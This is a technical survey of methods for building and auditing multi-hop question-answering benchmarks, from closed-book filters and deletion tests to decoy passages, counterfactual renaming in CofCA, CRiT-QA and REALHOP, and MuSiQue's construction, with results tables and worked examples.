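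Some of these results depend on what counts as abstaining. One model was asked how much protection copper horse armor, a recent addition to the game, gives. It replied that the item wasn't recognized in the game and so gave zero points. Thakur and colleagues counted such denials as failures because the model had no basis for them. When they counted denials as abstentions instead, the findings on retrieval held, but those on reasoning and release date changed.

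The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of four small open models short factual questions without any context. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

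A single line of the prompt could therefore change a model's grouped score considerably. Anyone publishing a rewritten benchmark should set the exact prompt wording and test at least one alternative.

### Whether recall is a shortcut

Researchers disagree about whether a model should get credit for what it remembers. *GRASP* (2026), a study of multi-hop question answering, calls it "cheating" when models rely on facts learned in training instead of combining the retrieved passages. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) gives credit for memory in its benchmark, WebDetective, where models search a closed copy of Wikipedia. If a model hasn't visited a page it needs, the researchers ask it for the missing fact and count a correct reply as having the evidence. A model can also earn extra credit for using memory to shorten its search.

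The disagreement is mostly about which skill to measure. Recall is a shortcut if a benchmark is meant to test reading, because a high score wouldn't show how well the model reads a private contract or yesterday's news. If the benchmark is meant to test answering questions by any means, remembering when the Cold War began is acceptable. Multi-hop reasoning is a harder case. A model that connects a remembered date to the India passage uses the intended skill, while one that has memorized the question with its answer doesn't, yet both give the same answer when the Cold War passage is missing.

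Memory can also influence a model without supplying the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) compared factual tasks with fictitious ones of the same structure and concluded that direct recall wasn't the main bias that memory introduced in recent models. Removing every question a model can answer from memory would therefore leave some of memory's effects in place.

Definitions of sufficiency also differ in whether they depend on the model. Chen and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, whoever reads them. *Sufficient Context* also defines it independently of the reader, calling a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. Li and colleagues define it by a particular model's success rate.

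Without the Cold War passage, the context for the India question is insufficient under the text-based definition. Under the model-based definition, it may be nearly sufficient, but only for a model that can recall 1947. On the same mix of complete and incomplete MuSiQue contexts, Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly 25% of the time and Kimi K2.6 43%.

A benchmark needs the text-based definition, since otherwise the correct labels would differ from model to model. But text-based labels can't exclude background knowledge entirely. *Sufficient Context* gives the example of a question asking which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, but only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France. In another example, the automatic rater labeled a context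 insufficient because the reader had to infer that a video game called *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Labeling instructions should specify which kinds of background knowledge a reader may use, or annotators will apply different standards.

### Closed-book filters

The simplest way to limit answering from memory is to ask a model each question without context and delete the questions it gets right. Jain and Garimella did this with GPT-4o, using a second language model to grade the answers.

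| Dataset | Questions before | Questions after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 2,291 | 69% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | 5,672 | 55% |
| MuSiQue, answerable questions | 2,417 | 1,489 | 38% |

Besides shrinking the question set, the filter probably removes questions about well-known subjects first, leaving a set about more obscure ones. It also removes questions that a model guesses correctly but keeps those it guesses wrong. For example, one remaining question asks which of two films came out first. GPT-4o got it wrong, but another model would still have an even chance of guessing correctly.

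A filter also works best against the model used to do the filtering. *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5 scored 25.0% in a closed-book test on MuSiQue, while GPT-4o-mini scored only 13.1%. A filter based on GPT-4o-mini would therefore leave many questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory.

Removing the questions that one model can answer from memory can distort a comparison even between equally knowledgeable models. Suppose models A and B can each recall the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions, with 250 questions in common. Filtering with A leaves 600 questions, of which A can recall none and B can recall 150, or 25%. Filtering with both models would leave 450 questions and remove B's advantage, but the problem would return with the next model. Each new filter also shrinks the dataset and makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

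### WebDetective's necessity tests

A closed-book filter checks only whether a model can answer the whole question. A model might fail the India question with no context but still know when the Cold War began, so the question would survive although that passage was unnecessary. WebDetective tests each fact separately. Its questions come with chains of sentences from linked Wikipedia pages, and its builders kept a question only if the model Qwen3-235B passed three checks:

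1. With no evidence, it doesn't give the correct answer.
2. With all the evidence, it does.
3. With any one sentence deleted, it doesn't.

A chain of $n$ facts requires $n+2$ runs, or six for a four-step question. People then reviewed the surviving questions for sound logic and for hints in the wording. The final benchmark has 200 questions.

By construction, Qwen3-235B would have a BNR of 100% on this evidence, apart from random variation between runs. This isn't guaranteed for a model that knows more. The second check also discards any question that Qwen3-235B can't answer with all the evidence, which limits the benchmark's difficulty. As with BNR, a model that abstains whenever a sentence is missing will make every sentence look necessary. Replacing real names with fictional ones reduces the dependence on a particular model's knowledge, though it has its own drawbacks.

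### Separate scores for answering and abstaining

Reporting separate scores makes recall and guessing easier to detect, though it doesn't prevent them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends that researchers publish abstention rates next to accuracy, because two models with 85% accuracy behave differently if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%.

In experiments by Sato and colleagues, a model trained only to answer had the best F1 on ordinary questions, but 24.8% of its answers had no support in the context, compared with 8.3% for their own method. A model trained to refuse uncertain questions was ready to answer only 57.0% of the time when the context contained just enough evidence. Either model could look good if researchers reported only its better measure.

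The most useful breakdown of results on a rewritten dataset gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for sufficient and insufficient contexts. Correct answers when the context is insufficient suggest recall, a remaining shortcut or a lucky guess, and a closed-book run can help to distinguish these. Wrong answers when the context is insufficient are failures to abstain. Abstentions when the context is sufficient show excessive caution or a failure to connect the facts.

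The drawback of separate scores is that they may not produce a single ranking. On WebDetective, o3-Pro answered the most questions correctly, 56.0%, but scored only 9.4% on a measure of whether models refuse when, and only when, they lack evidence. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best refusal score, 54.0%, but answered 13.5% of the questions correctly. Anyone combining the scores has to decide how many correct answers a justified refusal is worth, which depends on how people will use the model.

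## Renamed entities and competing evidence

The result of a deletion test depends on what the model remembers and whether it abstains when evidence is missing. Other rewrites keep all the supporting facts in the context, so every question still has an answer. The benchmark builder adds passages that point to a wrong answer, changes the names in the supporting passages, or does both.

In the India question, a passage dating Ghana's independence to 1957 gives a model a second country to choose from. Adding a passage that dates the launch of the satellite Sputnik to 1957 would make Ghana a more plausible wrong answer, because the context would then have two complete chains from an event to a year to a country. The chain through Sputnik is a competing path, meaning that its facts connect as well as the correct ones do, but it starts from an event the question doesn't ask about.

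### Adversarial documents and plausible false chains

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 of HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that 26 had a shortcut to the answer. In one, the intended chain goes from the singer Sachin Warrier to his former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and then to its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai by looking for the word "headquarters".

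To block such shortcuts, they made decoys from the passage containing the answer:

1. Replace the answer with a similar word, such as "Delhi" for "Mumbai".
2. Replace the passage's title, which usually names the entity linking the two supporting passages, with a random title from the dataset. Here, Tata Consultancy Services became Valencia Street Circuit.
3. If the title of the other supporting passage appears in the decoy, replace that too.
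4. Find a genuine passage that mentions the decoy's new title, and put both in the context in place of existing distractors.

The second and third steps disconnect the decoy from Warrier, so Mumbai remains the only correct answer. Without the fourth step, the decoy's title would appear nowhere else in the context, and a model could learn to ignore passages with isolated titles.

Adding the decoys lowered a baseline model's exact-match score from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the new failures, the model's answer included text from a decoy. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered items and found no decoy that contradicted the correct answer. After training on decoys, a version of the model that also learned to identify supporting sentences scored 44.65 when tested with decoys and 45.12 without them. It may have learned to connect the facts or just to recognize decoys. The DiRe scores that Trivedi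 and colleagues reported a year later suggest that many shortcuts remained.

Decoys also can't help when one passage contains the whole answer. For example, one question is who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* gives both the debut and the producers.

By 2024, these decoys no longer worked on large language models. Bhuiya and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 F1 on the original questions and 54.6 with decoys. They point out that no shared name links each decoy to another passage. The text may also have been too odd to mislead a model with some world knowledge. For example, the Mumbai decoy describes an IT company called Valencia Street Circuit in "Delhi, Maharashtra".

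They instead built a complete chain of false evidence. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs to fit the altered question. In the first, the team played its playoff games in the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that arena has 4,500 seats. The original question and evidence are unchanged, so the answer is still the capacity of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée.

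False chains lowered GPT-3.5's score from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 7.2 points with two false paragraphs and 14.1 with four. To test whether the connection between the paragraphs mattered, Bhuiya and colleagues also mixed paragraphs from different false chains. Connected paragraphs lowered scores more than mixed ones for three of the four large language models tested this way, although the difference for Llama-2-70B was under three points. Mixed paragraphs lowered scores more for GPT-3.5 and for Longformer, an older kind of model that the researchers had trained on HotpotQA.

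A false chain must be clearly wrong, and the hockey example arguably isn't. Teams usually play some playoff games at home, so a reader could defend 4,500 as an answer. The researchers inspected all 132 items made by changing an ordinary word like "home" and discarded 13 because of contradictions. They also gave five people 49 multiple-choice questions with only the relevant sentences from the real and false paragraphs. The average score was 70.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. The researchers concluded that the false paragraphs don't affect people, but the study can't show this because nobody answered the same questions without the false sentences.

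### Counterfactual chains in CofCA and CRiT-QA

Adding false chains does not change the correct answer, which a model may have memorized. Two other datasets changed the facts that support the correct answer.

*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. The old questions no longer fitted, so the model wrote three new ones for each passage, with two, three and four steps, and people checked them. GPT-4's exact-match score was 69.9 on ordinary HotpotQA questions, 53.1 on the new two-step questions and 42.3 on the four-step ones.

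*MemoReason* criticizes this comparison because the original and counterfactual sets contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty. A separate test by Wu and colleagues started from HotpotQA passages and used only two-step questions. GPT-4's score fell from 71.35 to 65.62 after the replacements and to 63.49 after the paraphrasing. The total drop of about 8 points is roughly half the gap in the main comparison.

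CofCA also asks about each step separately. On the two-step items, GPT-4 answered the full question and both steps correctly 36.3% of the time, and answered the full question correctly but got a step wrong 8.0% of the time. Most of its correct answers therefore came with correct steps, although Wu and colleagues present the 36.3% as a sign of inflated performance. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 13.3% and 17.7%, which fits their interpretation much better.

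*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps the original MuSiQue questions but replaces the chain of facts leading to each answer. Suppose a question asks which county the racing driver Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. The question keeps his name, but the passages give him an invented birthplace in an invented county. A language model rewrites the supporting passages to match. For each step in the correct chain, it also adds a false chain that diverges at that step. The wrong answers have the same type as the right one, so a model can't answer by picking the only county in the passages.

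The ablation separates the two changes. It shows exact-match scores with the original passages, with the rewritten ones, and with the false chains added.

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting passages | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Rewritten passages | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Rewritten passages and false chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing the facts lowered both models' scores more than adding the false chains did. The main results give Gemini's score on the complete dataset as 44.27 instead of 47.74, so the false chains may have lowered it by up to 6.6 points. The false chains also lengthen a context that otherwise contains only supporting passages, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their content from that of their length.

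All ten models that Yun and colleagues tested did worst on the four-step questions. Gemini scored 44.89 with two steps, 45.13 with three and 40.74 with four. But a four-step question also has twice as many false chains as a two-step one, so these scores don't separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of more false chains.

### How REALHOP rebuilds a question

Tao and colleagues' five-step method, REALHOP, also renames the people and things in the question. Their example question is, in effect, which museum displays the manuscript written by a certain man's son.

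The builder renames the man, Alan Reed, to Evan Hale. His son's manuscript, *River Notes*, becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The relations stay the same, so the answer is still a museum that displays a son's manuscript. Because the new names are invented, no model can have memorized the answer. The original passages about Reed and *River Notes* stay in the context, unchanged, as background.

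The builder then splits some relations into two premises. For example, the fact that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters* becomes two statements: the exhibition catalogue lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7, and the venue for entry E7 is Harbor Museum. Both are needed to infer the original fact. The builder does this for at least half of a question's steps, including the last, but counts each pair of premises as one step.

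**Adding competing paths.** For each step, a language model invents an alternative with a similar but wrong relation and continues it to a different answer:

| | Correct path | Competing path |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to Evan Hale | Son | Nephew |
| Manuscript | *Winter Letters* | *Cedar Pages* |
| Museum | Harbor Museum | West Museum |

Both manuscripts are now displayed in a named museum, so a model has to use the family relation to choose between them. To test the authorship step, the builder could instead add a manuscript that Hale's son translated but didn't write, and name the museum that displays it.

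Competing paths are either Strict or Flexible. In a Strict path, the only wrong relation is at the step being tested, and every question must keep at least one complete Strict path for each step. A Flexible path can also have wrong relations at later steps. For example, the son might have written another manuscript that a museum stores but doesn't display. The builder has to be careful here, because a second manuscript by the son could make the question ambiguous.

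The new facts about the correct path go into the passages that held the original evidence. A model chooses suitable passages for the competing facts and adds them there as ordinary sentences, without indicating that they lead to a wrong answer. The original text stays in order, and the builder records where each fact appears so it can be deleted later.

**Checking and freezing.** Programs check for missing facts, changes to the original text and incorrect locations. In a separate review, a model checks for mistakes in names and relations, unclear references and unintended correct answers. The builder removes faulty competing paths and discards any question that no longer has the required ones. Tao and colleagues ran the deletion tests only after freezing the dataset and didn't use the results to choose questions, so selection can't explain a high Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR).

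The checks are weaker for split relations. If the two premises don't properly depend on each other, the program records a warning but can still accept the question. In addition, the main deletion test removes a whole passage at a time, so it doesn't show whether both premises are necessary.

### Results on MuSiQue and FRAMES

Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions and compared each with its original. The share of evidence deletions that made a correct answer wrong (BNR) rose from 27.4% on the originals to 94.4% on the rebuilt questions, averaged across DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, compared with 86.1% to 88.7% of the originals.

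The set of questions each model answered correctly changed with the rewrite, so Tao and colleagues recalculated BNR using only the questions that each model got right in both versions. BNR still rose by 66.6 to 69.7 points, so the change in the set of questions can't explain the result.

An average of 94.4% means that few questions can have a step the model could skip. Even if all the answers that stayed correct after a deletion came from four-step questions with one unnecessary passage each, for at least three quarters of the questions it had answered correctly, the model must have failed after every deletion.

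Older models did much worse on the rebuilt questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs it attempted fell from 62.6% to 17.8%, and six older models fell by an average of 39.7 points. Tao and colleagues didn't calculate BNR for this comparison, so the drop shows that the questions became harder but gives little evidence about whether the models had used shortcuts before.

The method can also work without marked evidence. FRAMES links its questions to Wikipedia articles but doesn't list the reasoning steps, so a model inferred the steps and quoted evidence for each. On 81 of these questions, BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to 88.9–89.9%.

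### What each change contributes

Tao and colleagues tested several versions of 80 MuSiQue questions to find out which changes mattered. They dropped seven because the original question or its answer was defective, leaving 73. The table gives average accuracy for six older models, and accuracy and BNR for the three current ones.

| Version | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
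|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten evidence only | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With Flexible paths | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With Strict paths | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the evidence more than doubled BNR and lowered current models' accuracy by about two points. Adding either type of competing path then raised BNR by nearly 30 points. Compared with Strict paths alone, using both types raised BNR by only 4.5 points and lowered accuracy by 5.1. A builder who wants questions that depend on their evidence without being unnecessarily hard could reasonably use Strict paths alone.

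The version with only rewritten evidence shows why new names aren't enough. If the context mentions just one museum that displays a newly invented manuscript, a model can choose that museum without knowing who wrote the manuscript. This is the same shortcut as picking India because it is the only country with an independence date.

### From a high BNR to multi-hop reasoning

The new names almost guarantee part of the increase in BNR. The answer "Harbor Museum" should appear only in the passage for the last step, so no model can recall or find it once that passage is gone. Deleting that passage will therefore nearly always change the model's answer, whatever effect the other deletions have. This one deletion contributes 50% to BNR for a two-step question, 33% for a three-step question and 25% for a four-step one. With 430 two-step, 244 three-step and 116 four-step questions, the average contribution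 across all 790 is about 41%.

The 73 questions in the ablation have a similar mix. If deleting the last passage always changes the answer to these questions, the earlier passages must account for the rest of BNR. With rewritten evidence only, deleting an earlier passage would change the answer about 29% of the time. Adding both types of competing path would raise this to about 85%, so the competing paths account for most of the answer's dependence on earlier passages.

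Competing paths could raise BNR without any change in how a model reasons. Suppose a builder deletes the sentence saying that Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*. If there is no competing path, the model guesses Harbor Museum and is right. If there is one, the model follows the nephew's manuscript to West Museum and is wrong. The model is guessing in both cases, but only the wrong guess adds to BNR.

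Even random guessing would produce a fairly high BNR. With one competing answer for each step, a two-step question has three possible answers. A guess would be right a third of the time when the first passage is deleted and never when the second is deleted, so on average 17% of correct answers would stay correct. In the main experiment, only 5.7% to 6.2% did. Extra competing paths would lower the expected 17%, and so would a tendency to follow the one path that is still complete.

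The wrong answers are direct evidence that competing paths attract models. Even with the full context, 64.3% to 69.5% of them exactly matched the end of a planned competing path. The paper doesn't give the same figure for answers after a deletion, so it's unclear how often this attraction explains the high BNR.

Deleting a passage may also remove a competing fact that was inserted into it. Tao and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee a competing path will survive. If that path is broken too, it is harder to say why the model's answer changed.

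When the researchers removed a similar amount of background text as a control, 89.7% to 93.0% of correct answers to the rebuilt questions stayed correct, compared with 96.6% to 97.8% for the original questions. The rebuilt questions are therefore somewhat more sensitive to deletion in general, but this effect is far too small to account for a BNR of 94.4%. The control leaves the competing paths in place, so it doesn't test whether answers shift to those paths when evidence is missing.

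The stronger argument for REALHOP combines BNR with accuracy on the full context. Both museums display a manuscript, and nothing in either museum's passage identifies the one by Hale's son. Handling the passages separately therefore gives a model no good basis for choosing Harbor Museum. A model that answers around 80% of such questions correctly, but gets them wrong when any link is missing, is probably using the links.

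It may still use them in a simple way, such as finding the word "son", taking the title next to it and searching for that title elsewhere. This connects facts across passages but requires less understanding than many natural questions do. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR does not show whether the model used each step internally. A model might even reach the answer by ruling out the nephew's manuscript and choosing the other.

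### Long documents

For their third dataset, Tao and colleagues built 216 questions with evidence spread through documents from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts. The prompts are roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens long. In the same multiple-choice format, 16 models scored from 58.3% to 72.2% on the original questions, a 13.9-point range, and from 35.2% to 94.4% on the new ones, a 59.2-point range.

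A wide spread in scores makes it easier to tell models apart, and this one doesn't seem to be due to chance. When the models answered the new questions without options in three separate trials, the scores of 15 of the 16 varied by no more than about six points. But the originals served only as a guide to the style of these questions, and models may differ both in how well they search a long document and in how well they connect facts. Three of the four options are also the ends of competing paths, which makes the format harder than it looks.

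BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1% for the three models tested. Each figure covers only the questions that the model answered correctly. Qwen 3.7 Max answered 58 of 216 correctly (26.9%).

### Human spot checks

After the datasets were frozen, two people independently checked 100 of the 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions without seeing any model's answers. They judged whether the evidence matched the question and supported its answer, and whether each competing relation failed to meet the question's requirement.

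Both reviewers accepted 93 questions and rejected 2. A third person judged the other 5 correct, bringing the total to 98 out of 100. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The two errors came from pronouns that referred to the wrong thing. REALHOP inserts whole sentences into existing passages, so a phrase like "this manuscript" can end up after a sentence about *River Notes* when it should refer to *Winter Letters*. The long-document version rewrites the text around each insertion to avoid this, and all 50 questions sampled from it passed.

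These checks support the answer key, but they don't show how well people can answer the questions, because the checkers already had the answer and the relevant evidence. If people who saw only the question and its context often chose West Museum, some of the models' errors might come from confusing text.

### Costs of invented names and text

Renaming only part of an item can create a conflict with known facts. CRiT-QA keeps real names in the question, so a model that knows where Mark Dismore was born has to accept a false birthplace. If it gives the real county, it scores zero. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop from rewriting the passages to the difficulty of overriding memory, which is a different problem from connecting facts. For this reason, *MemoReason* treats partly renamed documents as a separate condition.

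Complete renaming removes the direct conflict but can still make questions harder. In *MemoReason*, all nine models did significantly worse on fully renamed versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names. Renaming can have a similar effect on questions that don't call for a memorized fact. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of mock politeness in dialogue, replaced the characters' names in 508 questions and left their dialogue unchanged. Four of the five models tested scored 3.54 to 9.74 points lower on average.

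A low score on invented names alone is therefore hard to interpret. As Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, point out, the chain may be too difficult, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally uses. Their solution is to generate two sets of documents from the same facts, one with real names and one with invented names, and compare the scores:

$$\text{knowledge advantage} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

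Because the two sets have the same structure, the difference comes from the names and what the model associates with them. In the experiments, this difference shrank in some cases when models could look up the documents, but it didn't disappear. REALHOP's comparison between original questions and rewritten evidence is harder to interpret, because the rewrite also splits relations and adds sentences.

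The replacements also have to be consistent with each other. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto should become the University of Metrovale. If 14 casualties consist of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures must still add up, and new dates must keep events in order. For the 100 documents in *MemoReason*, people spent about 200 hours checking such rules and the questions, and they corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs that a model had drafted.

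Text written by a model can also reveal how an item was made. GPT-4 wrote the misleading paragraphs in Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains but not the correct ones, so a model trained on the dataset could learn to reject paragraphs written in GPT-4's style. Yun and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in CRiT-QA, where a model wrote all the passages but produced the correct and false ones in separate stages. REALHOP is less exposed because both its correct and competing facts are newly written sentences. However, a model may still be able to identify those sentences by their style and ignore the rest of the passage.

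Keeping the original text can make it unclear whether two names refer to the same person. For example, a passage may describe Alan Reed's life in detail and then mention Evan Hale in one added sentence, without saying who he is. Facts about Reed, such as his nationality or profession, don't apply to Hale unless the new text says so, and a model that applies them to Hale could make an error unrelated to multi-hop reasoning. Renaming everything would prevent this confusion, but the builder would then have to keep every detail in the passage consistent.

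## Whether the combined facts form a meaningful question

A question can require a model to use every supporting fact and still make no sense, or be one that nobody would ask. In a footnote to their 2020 study, Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged that their sufficiency transform encourages a model to combine all the facts but does not address whether the combination is semantically meaningful or interesting. They called meaningful synthesis "somewhat subjective" because it depends on the particular facts and question. They therefore tested only for the minimum condition that information from one fact affects how a model selects or uses another.

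The India question meets that minimum once the context includes the passage on Ghana. But the Cold War and India's independence are linked only by a shared year, and it's hard to see why anyone would identify a country this way. The question also has a single answer only within its context, because Pakistan became independent in 1947 too.

### Four requirements

To be meaningful, a question that combines facts must meet at least four requirements, which this section calls dependence, clarity, inference and interest. A question can meet some and fail others.

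Dependence means that one fact constrains the choice of the next. Min and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. Many passages could give a university's city, but only the one on Hefferline determines which city is right. They contrast this with a question that asks which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers. A reader who finds that Childers was from England can answer it without looking up Roth.

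Clarity means that a reader can understand the question and that it has one correct answer. One question in MuSiQue asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia, and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Another asks which county borders the one that Bancroft is in. This question is just as easy to read, but it has more than one correct answer because several counties border that one.

A question requires inference if answering it takes more than looking up facts. The Namibia question fails this requirement because a reader can look up the first president, Sam Nujoma, and then his successor. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a question that passes. Probably no source states the answer, so a reader has to infer it by comparing Aristotle's dates with the invention of the laptop. Inference is the most debatable of the four requirements.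 Chaining lookups is a useful skill, and testing only that skill is a flaw only in a benchmark presented as a measure of broader reasoning.

A question is interesting if somebody might want to know the answer. A shopper might well wonder whether it's normal to find parsley in several sections of a grocery store, which is one of the questions Geva and colleagues collected. By contrast, one question in MuSiQue is how many Germans live in the former colony on Aruba's continent that Prazeres's country governed. Some people may want to know how many Germans live in Brazil, but they would name the country instead of describing it this way.

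### How MuSiQue builds questions from single-hop ones

MuSiQue is an alternative to rewriting multi-hop questions. Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and joined them as follows:

1. Remove likely errors, such as questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly.
2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The two questions must come from different paragraphs, and three automatic checks test whether the name refers to the same thing in both.
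3. Drop pairs that a model can answer without connecting them.
4. Join the remaining pairs into structures of two to four steps, some of which branch.
5. Divide the questions so that training and test questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph.
6. Give each question a context of 20 paragraphs.
7. Have crowd workers write each structure as one question.

The third step, called disconnection filtering, is the main defense against shortcuts. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two single-hop questions, $a_1$ and $a_2$ their answers, and $q_2^{\text{masked}}$ the second question with $a_1$ blanked out. With $C$ as the context and $M$ as a strong trained model, the filter aims to keep a pair only if

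$$M(q_1, \varnothing) \neq a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_2^{\text{masked}}, C) \neq a_2.$$

The first condition excludes pairs whose first question the model can answer from memory. The second excludes pairs like the one about Kurt Vonnegut's satirical novel, which a model can answer without knowing the author. In practice, the filter uses F1 thresholds instead of exact answers, and it doesn't check whether a model can answer $q_2$ from memory.

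The filter kept 74.5% of the first questions and 26.5% of the second ones. Trivedi and colleagues then used models trained on MuSiQue itself to estimate that repeating the filter on the finished validation set would keep 87.7% of the first questions and 79.0% of the second ones. A model trained on similar data could therefore still answer about a fifth of the second questions with the linking name hidden.

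The choice of distractors also matters. Trivedi and colleagues took theirs from paragraphs that support other single-hop questions in their collection, to make them resemble the real evidence. When they used ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs instead, a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 66.4 F1 at identifying the supporting ones. With distractors from the collection, it scored zero. The same precaution is useful for any builder who adds text to a context.

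In the last step, workers saw the single-hop questions and their paragraphs, then wrote one question that used all of them. The instructions encouraged short questions and implicit inferences. Seventeen workers, chosen from 100 who took a qualifying round, wrote the 24,814 questions.

### Unanswerable versions

Each question also has an unanswerable version. The builder picks one of the question's single-hop steps at random and makes a context in which no paragraph contains the answer to that step. This is safer than deleting only the marked passages, as the 2020 transform does, because the builder knows the answer to every step and can exclude every paragraph that mentions the chosen step's answer.

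The labels still aren't perfect. One researcher judged whether each of 50 contexts was sufficient and agreed with the label on 45. Some of the five disagreements may have been the researcher's mistakes, but any wrong labels would limit the grouped score a careful model could reach.

### What MuSiQue achieved

To compare the datasets fairly, Trivedi and colleagues trained the models on about 20,000 questions from each and had the same group of people answer 125 questions from each. All scores are answer F1.

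| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

HotpotQA's DiRe score is higher than the 59.8 from 2020, probably because the researchers used a stronger model this time. The human scores come from the 7 of 15 candidates who qualified by scoring above 75 on all three datasets, so they show what capable and careful readers can do.

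The best model scored 49.8 F1 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. Trivedi and colleagues describe this gap as three times as large as on earlier datasets. It has probably closed since then. The three current models that Tao and colleagues tested averaged 87.4% accuracy on 790 MuSiQue questions, although accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable.

The drop of more than 30 points for the single-paragraph model is MuSiQue's best-known result, but on its own it could just mean that the questions are harder. The best multi-hop model also scored 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A better test is to remove the disconnection filter and see which models benefit:

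| Version of MuSiQue | Single-paragraph model | Model that reads all paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| With the filter | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |

Reading all the paragraphs together barely helped without the filter, but the advantage grew to 10 points with it, as one would expect if the filter had removed questions that don't require connecting facts. The comparison is imperfect because a program wrote the questions for the unfiltered version.

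The unanswerable versions widened the difference further. When the models also had to label both contexts correctly, the single-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Which requirements the filters enforce

Disconnection filtering ensures that the steps of a question depend on each other, but only for the models used in the filter. Current models know more than those models did, and MuSiQue's low Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) of 27.4% shows that they can often answer without a supporting passage.

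MuSiQue only partly ensures that its questions are clear. The automatic checks remove many faulty single-hop questions and mismatched names, and the workers rejected another 8% of the links they saw. But no step tests whether the finished question has a second correct answer, which is possible because a single-hop question with one answer in its source paragraph may have others elsewhere.

Nothing enforces inference. The workers could leave some steps implicit, but each step is still a question that a single paragraph answers.

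The procedure also didn't require the combined questions to be interesting. Workers could reject a structure if a linking name referred to two different things, but not for being pointless. The filter may even favor contrived questions, since it checks whether two questions share a name and whether a model can answer one with that name hidden. Neither has much to do with whether anyone would want to combine them.

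### Seven defective questions

Tao and colleagues found several such problems when they prepared 80 MuSiQue questions for their ablation of REALHOP. They picked out the questions that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, checked these by hand and removed seven from the sample:

| What the question asks | Answer in the dataset | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The child of Mahmoud Mirza's father | Ahmad Shah Qajar | Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of that father |
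| The team of the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year | Egypt national football team | The player's club is also correct |
| A mountain visible from Portland | Tualatin Mountains | Several mountains are visible |
| The county bordering Bancroft's county | Haliburton County | Several counties border it |
| When three carmakers opened US assembly plants | 1981 | Models answer "early 1980s", which doesn't match |
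| When Lexus changed the body style of the RX 350 | Sales began worldwide in April 2012 | The answer is a sentence instead of a date |
| How certain people were expelled from a natural boundary | The dynasty regrouped and defeated the Portuguese | The four steps don't form a single understandable question |

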